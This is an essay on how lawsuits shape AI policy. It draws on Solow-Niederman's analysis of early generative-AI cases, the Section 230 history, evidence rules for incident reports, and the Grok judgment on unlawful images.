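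U.S. aviation law offers a compromise. Plaintiffs suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence, though they can prove the same facts by other means. Legislators could protect AI incident reports similarly, while leaving test records and messages available to the courts. This would hurt plaintiffs who cannot afford their own experts, because they would lose a cheap source of expert analysis.

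Lawsuits can supply information to legislators in return, but a defendant may find a way to avoid disclosing it. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) describes a libel suit that OpenAI tried to move to federal court. The judge told the company to name each member of one of its corporate entities so he could determine whether his court had jurisdiction. OpenAI withdrew its request and let the case return to state court.

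Suits can also lead to legislation, as they did with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. In 1991 a federal judge found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The two rulings gave services a reason not to moderate. Congress passed Section 230 within a year. In 1997 an appeals court interpreted the new law very broadly, and courts still largely follow that reading. The episode suggests that a legislature can correct a bad precedent quickly, but that an early court interpretation of the new law can last for decades.

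### When court cases make AI policy

Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that judges already regulate AI, even if no one calls it regulation. When a court rules against one developer, others learn what they may do, and they may change their behaviour even if the ruling does not strictly apply to them. She based her analysis on fourteen early lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about copyright.

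She sees advantages in this. A judge decides based on the facts of an actual dispute, which can produce a rule that fits better than one based on speculation about the future. A suit can turn one person's injury into a public issue, and it may be the only option when a legislature is deadlocked.

The same focus on one dispute can produce a bad rule if the dispute is unusual. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, its complaint included an AI-generated picture of footballers with merged arms and an unnaturally bent leg. Solow-Niederman worries that ugly images like this could influence a judge even though they have little to do with copyright. The chatbot suits carry a similar risk, because a rule that a court makes for a teenager whom a chatbot helped to die might also govern what the chatbot can say to a grieving adult.

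Early cases can also influence later ones too much. Her example is a suit by Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher's summaries of legal points to train a search engine. She feared that the outcome would shape cases about chatbots trained on very different material. When the judge ruled against Ross in February 2025, he noted that the case did not involve generative AI. She recommends narrow rulings of this kind.

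She is also concerned that most of the early suits came from established authors, artists and companies and went to a few judges in northern California. But in June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling within days of each other on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books, disagreed about how much weight to give the harm to authors' sales. The chatbot cases are more concentrated, because California has coordinated its state suits against OpenAI before a single judge. The attorneys general have spread their suits across many states, which involves more judges but also exposes the company to conflicting orders.

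The Grok judgment could become an influential early case in Europe. The court held that xAI, because it controls Grok, is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whoever types the prompt. This reasoning is convincing for undressing images, which are easy to recognise and have little value to anyone else. It is less convincing for libel or dangerous technical advice, where a developer often cannot tell whether an answer is unlawful without knowing the facts or the user's purpose. xAI takes a different view of responsibility, and in July it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*).

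Part of Solow-Niederman's remedy is more litigation. If people with less money could sue over more kinds of harm, no single case would dominate. She also wants judges to decide new technological questions narrowly, and lawmakers to use the results when writing broader rules. Narrow rulings would suit most claims for damages, but they are of little use to plaintiffs who want to stop the next generation of models, because a judge would have to decide a question about the whole industry in one case.
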